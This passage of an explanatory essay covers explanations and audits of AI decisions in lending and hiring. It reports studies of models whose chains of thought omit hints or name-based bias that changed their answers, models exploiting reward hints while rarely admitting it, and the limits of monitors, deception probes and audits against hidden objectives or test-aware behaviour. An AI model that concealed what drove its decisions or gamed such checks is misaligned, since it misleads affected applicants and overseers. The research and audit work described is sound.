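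The paper recommends checking the text afterwards. Software can test whether every feature mentioned was among those supplied, whether each stated direction matches the sign of the attribution, and whether the top factor appears. If a test fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. These checks require extracting the claims from the prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to do this, and it made no mistakes in 94 of the 100 narratives they inspected by hand. This is accurate enough to catch most reversals, but a lender that only has to name factors could avoid the problem by using a fixed phrase for each reason code.

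### A true reason that leaves the family refused

An explanation can pass all these checks and still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing that has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home. This rule has the same form as the lender's, which refuses anyone with either high credit use or a recent late payment.

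Arunkumar calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without the person having to ask for something different. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let C be the cited facts that the person could change without changing the request. The explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

$$C\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i$$

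An explanation has to include at least one fact from every independent reason. The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses the second. Citing a single correct reason is enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. This was the case in one set of software permissions, where every reason for refusal involved the user's role.

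The study covers seven rule systems, three for US benefits and four for access to software. Because the rules are exact, a program could check whether each explanation was recourse-valid, meaning that it offered a way out of the refusal. In six of the systems, for at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons, no single reason was enough to offer a way out. Arunkumar then scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models and tested whether common checks could identify the recourse-valid ones.

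The scores below measure how well each check separates recourse-valid explanations from those that aren't. Each score is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen valid explanation higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Check | Refusals tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation give a true reason? | One reason (small open models) | 0.93 |
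| Does the explanation give a true reason? | Several reasons (all 20 models) | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Luna rates whether the reasons are correct | Several reasons | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna rates whether changing the cited facts would work | Several reasons | 0.97 |

Checking whether the reason was true worked well when there was only one reason and was useless when there were several. The last row is encouraging because the same judge did far better when asked about the outcome. But another judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 0.67 on that question, and Arunkumar could tell the good judge from the poor one only because the right answers were known.

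The strongest commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so for 23% to 70%. For refusals with four or more independent reasons, even the strongest group averaged 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all the open models that had been below 90%. Giving the language model the complete list of reasons worked better still, and three small models then averaged 95%. When one of the better open models had to explain refusals without seeing the rules, its rate fell from 97% to 58%, and in the housing cases from 100% to 15%.

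These percentages are generous to the models, because an explanation counts as valid if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests. Arunkumar also had 13 models address the applicant directly, then applied the specific changes they proposed. The advice reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons rested on facts the applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship, which left nothing useful to advise. Those shares give every possible combination of facts equal weight, so they don't describe real applicants. The study did not measure whether the models would tell someone that no change could help.

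### How a model describes its own work

When a language model itself recommends refusing a loan, it can explain the recommendation in two ways. The lender can ask for reasons after the answer, or have the model write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Reasons written afterwards can't have caused the decision. The model reads its chain of thought while producing the answer, so this text can cause the decision, but it may not include everything that mattered.

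Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that the model described its own method inaccurately. One path through the model estimated the approximate size of the sum. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together the two paths produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

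The model's answer was correct, and it described a correct method, but it had not used that method. It had presumably learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition. Similarly, a language model trained on large amounts of text about lending could describe how careful lenders decide, regardless of what led it to answer "deny".

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a chain of thought can omit a cause of the model's answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with a cue that favored one answer. In some tests the cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)", and in others it was a remark that suggested an answer. The models often followed the cue to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported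 such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". After ordinary examples, Claude 1.0 wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and correctly answered that the sentence was plausible. After examples in which the right answer was always "(A)", it wrote that the phrase is not common in soccer and probably refers to a yard line in American football or golf, and it chose "(A) implausible". Anyone who read only the second explanation would think the model had simply misunderstood the phrase.

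### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Both of those models are obsolete. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these chains of thought reveal what influenced the model's answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.

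*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the source of those rates, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. A loan officer's covering note could easily influence a model in the same way. A model's family and training method mattered more than its size.

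The best of these results are much better than those of 2025, but comparisons between studies are rough. Young judged the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the opinion hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

A lender that saves only the final memo discards the chain of thought, which is the text most likely to mention an improper influence. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress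 it, but word counts can't establish that, because a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it. With some models, customers can't see the chain of thought at all.

### Names that changed the decision but not the reasons

Exam questions with planted hints are quite different from loan applications or CVs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a real task, choosing candidates for interview. They gave language models the same CVs under different names that signalled race and sex, and always instructed the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the names made almost no difference. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black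 candidates over white ones and women over men.

The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or sex, both by keyword and with another language model, and found none. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length. In one setting, its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates, and its decision on 63 CVs changed when only the name changed. Its reasoning for those 63 did not mention race or sex either.

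Some of the 63 decisions may have changed because of ordinary variation between runs, in which case there was no influence to report. Chance can't explain the overall gap, though. In the open models, the researchers also identified patterns of internal activity associated with race and sex and shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the models read the CVs. This cut the gap to below 2.5 points in every test, so those patterns had very probably been affecting the decisions.

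Suppose a man is rejected for a job and told in writing that his CV shows too little experience managing projects. This could be true, and an employer could defend it. But if the same CV would have led to an interview under a woman's name, his lack of experience was at most part of the reason. Nothing in the explanation would lead him to suspect this, and the recruiter who approved the rejection would have no more information than he does.

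### The case for reading the reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. They repeated the hint test on three small models and found that, by its standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful. They then examined those chains of thought in other ways.

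In one test, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. The chains of thought in those cases had therefore helped produce the answer, even though they never mentioned the hint. In another test, the researchers generated up to 128 chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

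This is a good argument against dismissing chains of thought as decoration. It helps the applicant less, because she gets only one notice, and it may omit a reason that would have appeared in some of 16 attempts. A text can also help produce an answer while hiding where the answer came from. The hint may change what the model writes, and the writing may then lead to the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this path, which is why they call such texts partly faithful. Such a text still leaves out the hint, which is what matters to someone who needs to know what counted against her.

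Written reasoning should be more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. Karvonen and Marks suggest this may explain their result, since a model can judge a CV immediately and then write a plausible explanation. If a lender instead asks for the ratio of an applicant's debts to her income, and the figures are scattered through a long letter, the model may have to write down each figure to calculate the ratio correctly. An auditor could check those steps against the letter, or alter one and see whether the ratio changes. The decision to refuse a loan at a certain ratio might still depend on something the written steps don't show.

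Reasoning text is also useful to investigators when it contains something damaging. If a lender reads in a memo that the applicant's street suggests a low income, it has a specific lead that the word "deny" alone could hardly have provided. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence, as the 63 CVs show.

Researchers are trying to detect individual unfaithful texts. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on circuit tracing. The method picks the few most informative tokens in each sentence of a chain of thought and traces the internal steps behind them. It then builds two graphs of how the sentences relate to each other, one from the internal steps and one from the model's representation of the written text. The more the graphs differ, the more suspicious the text. The method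 outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets, but it needs white-box access. It was also scored against labels based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, since nobody has a complete record of what the models computed.

Developers may be able to train models to be more faithful, and the large differences between model families in Young's study suggest that training already has an effect. Chen and colleagues found that the usual method, rewarding right answers, improved faithfulness modestly at first and then stopped helping. When models learned to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model rewarded for mentioning hints could learn to mention anything that looks like one, whether or not it affected the answer. The model would then score well on the test without being any more faithful.

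### Why fluent reasons may not be legally accurate

Regulation B requires a lender to describe the factors it actually considered or scored. How well an explanation reads doesn't affect whether it meets this requirement, and good prose can make a mistake harder to notice.

A lender that uses a scoring model can meet the standard by computing the reasons first and using the language model only to word them. Any weakness in the computation then carries over into the wording. For example, "The most influential factor was your credit use" sounds definite even if the late payment would have ranked first against a different baseline. Overlapping inputs can also make a reason look unimportant. The credit model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* used a loan grade that already reflected the applicant's credit record, so a past default by itself ranked 16th of 17 inputs, although it had influenced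 the grade. An explanation that followed the attributions perfectly would probably mention the grade and omit the default, even though the default is what an applicant could check and dispute.

Completeness matters too. If a lender refused someone for two independent reasons and stated only one, its explanation would be true, like the one Gemma gave the family with the home, but Regulation B does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason.

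With the applicant's letter, the lender has no computed reasons to start from. Getting the same reasons from the model 100 times would show only that the model is consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying the 1 every time without ever doing it. Having a second language model judge the explanation would not settle the matter either. In Arunkumar's study, three judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a high mark for correctness, but their marks were barely related to whether the explanation gave a true reason (0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). Those judges could read the rules, whereas a judge of the lender's memo would have only the letter and the memo, and so would be assessing whether the reason sounds right.

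The lender can still use the memo to decide what to test. If it gives 90% credit use as the reason, the lender can change that figure throughout the letter and run the model again, which tests the reason without relying on the model's own account.

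## What can an auditor establish without a full trace?

An auditor needs only a model's outputs to test whether changing a figure in an applicant's letter changes the decision. Outputs are also enough to compare results across groups, measure error rates and show that the model has a certain ability. They can't prove that the model has no hidden aim. Access to the model's internals helps an auditor check for one, but can't yet rule it out.

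### Proving presence and absence

| Claim about a model | Can outputs establish it? |
|---|---|
| It selects women less often than men | Yes, by counting decisions |
| It misreads the applicant's debts in 2% of letters | Yes, if someone knows the right figures |
| It can guess ethnicity from a street name | Yes, if it guesses better than chance |
| A woman's name lowers a CV's chances | Yes, with a paired test |
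| It never holds a street name against anyone | Only within limits, for letters like the tested ones |
| It has no hidden aim | No |

An auditor can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. If the auditor tries and fails, the model may still have the ability, because a different prompt might have worked.

Suppose an auditor runs n randomly chosen letters and the model misbehaves on none of them. If it misbehaves on a share p of all such letters, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

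$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean letters, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%, which allows up to 300 cases in a million applications. This limit assumes that future letters resemble the tested ones and that the model behaves the same way in a test as at work. The test would miss a backdoor that reacts to a secret phrase, because a random letter is very unlikely to contain the phrase.

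### How to run a paired test

In a paired test, the auditor compares applications that differ in one attribute. Suppose an employer's language model reads one CV at a time and answers whether to interview the candidate. To test for an effect of sex, the auditor would:

1. Take 200 real CVs and make two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Pronouns have to match the name, but everything else stays the same. The test needs many different names, since a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.
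2. Run each version 20 times with the employer's own prompt, model version and settings. Alternating between the two versions ensures that an update partway through affects both.
3. Calculate each version's interview rate, and subtract the woman's rate from the man's for each CV.
4. Average the 200 differences and calculate a 95% interval.

With an average difference of d̄, a standard deviation of s and n CVs, the interval is

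$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

If the men's versions get interviews 30% of the time and the women's 24%, the average difference is 6 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval is 6 ± 3.5 points, or 2.5 to 9.5. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The n in the formula is the 200 CVs, not the 8,000 runs. An auditor who treated every run as a separate candidate would get an interval from 4.1 to 7.9, which is too narrow because 20 runs of one CV provide little information about other CVs. For the same reason, adding CVs helps more than adding runs. Doubling the CVs would narrow the margin from 3.5 points to 2.5, while doubling the runs per CV would narrow it to 3.2 at best.

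The auditor can also swap one woman's name for another as a control. If the rates change just as much, the model may be reacting to particular names rather than to sex.

The auditor needs to use the employer's own prompt because an artificial one can hide the problem, as the simple prompts did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. If the tool ranks candidates against each other, the auditor also has to place each version of a CV in the same pool of competitors, one at a time.

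### What a paired test adds to a bias audit

In a paired test, the two versions of each CV list the same experience and differ only in the name. If their interview rates differ by more than chance can explain, the name caused the difference. A bias audit can't isolate the effect of the name in this way because it compares different people, who may also differ in experience.

A paired test measures only the effect of the attribute the auditor changed. Suppose the tool that selected 30% of men and 20% of women in the earlier bias audit also produced the 6-point difference in the paired test. The name might then account for about 6 points of the 10-point gap between men and women. The other 4 could come from experience, or from clues to sex that the auditor left unchanged in the CVs, such as a women's college.

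Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If the model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, the overall difference may be close to zero, so the auditor should also calculate the difference for each type of job.

The same method works for one person. Suppose a rejected man's CV leads to an interview in 40% of 400 runs under his own name and in 52% of 400 runs under a woman's name. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19. This is good evidence that his name lowered his chances, although it can't show that the single run that rejected him would have ended differently.

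### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The questions in the table apply these levels to the refused loan applicant.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | Does "deny" change if the letter leaves out her street? |
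| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of the next token | How close was the decision? |
| De facto white-box | Any test on the internals, but no copy of the parameters | Does a pattern for low income push the model towards "deny"? |
| White-box | The parameters, the internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Does a little extra training bring out a hidden ability? |
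| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the company's own test results | Did the lender fine-tune the model on letters from a biased branch? |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels of access rather than a step above them. An auditor may have every parameter without knowing which data the company used, or have every document without being able to run the model. When a lender rents its model, the evidence is split between the lender, which has the prompts and the applicants' letters, and the provider, which has the parameters and the training data.

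Casper and colleagues give four reasons why black-box access is not enough. First, a model can receive far more inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and miss failures that unusual inputs trigger. Second, auditors can't test the parts of a system separately. If the system has a filter for offensive answers, they can't tell whether the model avoids giving such answers or the filter removes them. Third, the results depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer that knows the questions can fix those answers without fixing the model. Fourth, explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable, as the attacks on LIME and SHAP showed.

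With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is more efficient than trial and error. With outside-the-box access, they can trace a problem to a dataset or a decision by the developer. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which now does this kind of auditing, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Google, which had an interest in the opposite conclusion, argued in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code.

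*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, whereas documents describe what the company says it built. It adds that black-box tests are easy to repeat and work on any kind of model. It also says their results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong if the provider updates the model after the audit or the model can distinguish tests from real use. The two papers are still compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

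*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure and source code in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify them as outside-the-box. So when an auditor claims white-box access, readers still need to ask what it covered. For the same reason, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods.

### Searching for a hidden aim

Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026), of the company Lexsi Labs, argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that new AI rules increasingly call for evidence that tests of outputs can't provide. They accept that such tests are enough to show that a model has an ability or to establish limits on how biased it is, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never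 had a hidden objective, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

This reasoning is hard to fault. Their survey of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks is weaker evidence, because they judged for themselves what access each one assumes and checked only four against the original legal text. They are right that outputs can establish a claim about bias if the claim is narrow, for example that names change interview rates by less than 2 points for this prompt and this kind of CV. Outputs can't establish that a tool never discriminates, because that is also a claim of absence.

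Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind auditing game as evidence that more access helps. Teams searched a model for hidden objectives, and those with tools for studying the model's internals did clearly better than a team without access to the data. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data, which matters because a company could agree to share one and refuse the other.

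Linear probes are simple formulas that predict something from a model's internal activity, such as whether an answer is honest. In the cited work, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If deception were rare, though, most of the answers a probe flagged would be honest. With 10 deceptive answers among 10,000, it would flag nearly all 10, along with about 100 honest ones. To use a probe, an auditor needs access to the model's internal activity and a set of test examples, which outside auditors rarely get under current rules.

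Internal methods aren't reliable either. Mahale's 15,840 analyses of one small model often led to conflicting statements, and a probe can predict deception without measuring its cause. A developer could also train a model to score well on the probe. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, since regulators might replace one weak kind of evidence with another that only looks more scientific.

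Their answer is a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of evidence about a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons:

- a probe that detects when a prompt asks for such help
- an experiment that disables the parts of the model said to cause the refusal
- a comparison of the model before and after its safety training.

An independent body would set minimum standards in advance. The auditor would work in a secure computing environment that keeps the parameters sealed, and would publish the result even if the claim failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the first two tests are practical today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. If such evidence cannot be reproduced, they want regulators to ask companies to support narrower claims. Regulators could reasonably do that now, because no current method can support the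 broadest claims.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some auditors gained much deeper access in late 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they wanted this access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a company may use a model internally long before then, and many risks depend on how well the company monitors the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

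Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

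METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

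A committee of the UK Parliament then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work "hard for others to verify". Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, although they know where the gaps are.

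OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The table is based on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on announcements by two of the assessors: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
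|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a late stage of training | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
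| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, without payment from OpenAI |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose that OpenAI declined.

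Transluce gets access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can publish results only about released models, although Apollo Research argued for this kind of access partly on the grounds that serious risks can arise before release.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

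Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". If Cotra is right, even full access would give assessors more evidence but no agreed standard for judging it.

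Under these arrangements, auditors examine models and the companies that develop them, not decisions about individuals. For example, METR's staff could study a model at Anthropic for months without seeing a letter from a loan applicant.

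## Can decisions be built so that they stay traceable?

Auditors need deep access to a model mainly because nobody can read the reasons for its decisions. A lender can avoid much of this problem by using a model that people can read, such as the scoring formula with three features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

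Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If one in ten explanations is wrong, an applicant can't tell whether hers is.

People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS, the tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but many may not know it is missing. COMPAS also uses more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

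### Do readable models predict less well?

For data in tables with meaningful features, Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate. Three simple rules about a defendant's age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. In a project on failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Rudin's team gained more from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data.

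Credit data support the objection more strongly. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, improved the AUC by 3 to 5 points. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The ensembles therefore ranked 3 to 5 more of every hundred such pairs correctly, which could be worth a lot to a large lender.

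A lender can keep most of that gain while restricting how the model behaves. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested boosted trees on five public credit datasets, with and without limits that allow a feature to move the predicted risk in only one direction. The limits typically reduced the AUC by between 0% and 2.9%. On the two largest datasets, with about 150,000 and a million records, the loss was usually below 0.2%. The Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, barely changed in some cases but worsened by 10% or more in others. The limits may therefore matter very little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but they could matter more to one that uses the probabilities to set interest rates.

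Restricted trees can still be hard to read, because there can be hundreds of them and their features can interact. An additive model called an explainable boosting machine is easier to read. It fits small trees to one feature at a time, cycling through the features repeatedly, then combines each feature's trees into a single curve. A lender can see from the credit-use curve how much 90% use counts against an applicant. Developers can also add terms for chosen pairs of features. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2023 test in which these models performed about as well as boosted trees.

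A readable model removes doubt about how a decision was calculated, but when someone summarises that calculation, the main reason they give can still depend on the baseline the lender chooses.

### Extracting facts from a letter and scoring them

None of these models can read a letter, so a lender could have a language model extract the facts from it, a person or a rule check them, and a readable model score them. *CredWise* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which the credit model is one part of a larger system that helps people make decisions.

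Suppose the applicant writes in November, and the lender tells the language model to fill in three fields and quote the sentence that supports each one.

| Field | Extracted value | Quoted sentence | Credit bureau's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 30% | "I got down to 30% in spring, but I'm back at 90%." | 90% |
| Months since late payment | 10 | "I missed my January payment." | 10 |
| Years of history | 4 | "I got my first card four years ago." | 4 |

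Software can confirm that each quotation appears in the letter, but all three do, so this doesn't reveal the mistake. The comparison with the credit file does, as would a loan officer who read the first sentence. Without either check, the applicant would score 0.2 and get the loan, but the correct figure lowers her score to −1.6, and the lender refuses her.

Every step from the three checked facts to the refusal is now traceable. The lender can compute the reasons as it would for any scorecard, and can repeat the calculation in two years even if the provider has retired the language model. The applicant's tone and street name can't affect the score directly, because the formula has no terms for them. She also needs only the list of facts to correct a wrong one, not an explanation of the language model.

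The extraction itself remains opaque, so the lender can't say why the model chose 30% over 90%, or why it missed a fact in another letter. An applicant's writing style could still affect her result if the model makes more mistakes with unusual English. The design also fails if a field requires a judgement, such as "financial responsibility, from 1 to 5", because the language model would then make much of the decision. A field is safer if two people who read the same letter would enter the same value.

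Extraction errors are much easier to measure than unfaithful reasons, because there is usually a right answer for each fact in a letter. The lender can draw 500 letters at random, have two people record the facts separately and settle their differences, then compare the results with the model's. If the model gets credit use wrong in 15 letters, its estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. If all three fields have that error rate and the errors are independent, the model makes at least one error in about 9% of letters.

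Some errors matter more than others, so the lender should score each letter twice, once with the facts people found and once with the facts the model found, and count how many decisions change. It should also compare error rates between groups of applicants. This sample measures only the language model's errors, so the lender needs a second comparison, after the checks, to learn how many errors get through.

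The design loses any information that has no field. If the applicant paid late because she was ill, the formula ignores her illness. The lender could add a field for it if enough past letters mention illness to estimate its effect. The lender could also let a loan officer, who can see that the formula ignores illness, overrule the score and record why.

### Language models with named concepts

Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, has tried to make the language model itself readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its model, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The company has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on the model and invited partners to get in touch.

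The researchers first used software to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts, one of which concerns legal relations between tenants and landlords. They then trained the model to pass its internal activity through a layer of concepts just before the output. An ordinary model uses its final list of numbers, h, to score every possible token. Steerling first splits that list into three parts:

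$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, adds up the patterns of the named concepts, each weighted by how active it is. The second, û, does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training, and ε is whatever remains. The last step only multiplies and adds, so the raw score of any token y splits exactly in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y)=w_y\cdot\hat{k}\;+\;w_y\cdot\hat{u}\;+\;w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

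where w_y is the list of parameters for that token.

Suppose "deny" scores 2.0 higher than "approve", and named concepts contribute 0.3 of that gap, unnamed concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.2. The lender could correctly report that "credit card debt" contributed 0.2 and "late payments" 0.1, but these two reasons would explain only 15% of the gap.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 87.6% of the contributions to the base model's output and 89.3% in the version trained to follow instructions. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) ran the base model on one short sentence and found that named concepts made up only 7% to 18% for each token. A single sentence is weak evidence, and the two measures may differ, but the result suggests that most of the 87.6% comes from unnamed concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable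 Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the company identifies an unnamed concept from the words that concept promotes most, so part of the model still has to be explained after training, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

The unexplained remainder is harder to eliminate. Guide Labs kept it because a comparison model without it was noticeably less capable. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks, but it may still matter for some answers.

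An applicant who sees the concept name "credit card debt" also learns only the topic, not that 90% was too high. An opaque network still determines which concepts become active, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also warn that a concept named "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. In a loan application, a concept named "neighbourhoods" could similarly carry information about ethnicity. Its name would then be misleading, even though its calculated contribution would be exact.

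The design does help with the problem of defining absence. Steerling is trained to fill in masked tokens, so an auditor who masks the sentence about the late payment is comparing the letter with a kind of input the model was trained on. An ordinary model isn't trained on lists of zeros.

#### Similar training passages

The release announcement said Steerling could trace its output to the training data that drove it. The August paper makes a weaker claim. The software converts the model's internal activity for a piece of output into a form it can compare with about 11 billion stored passages, then returns the most similar ones. Madsen and colleagues state that this shows similarity but not causation. A passage about late payments could therefore top the list without having influenced the word "deny". Testing whether it had would require a causal method of training data attribution.

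#### Performance and outside tests

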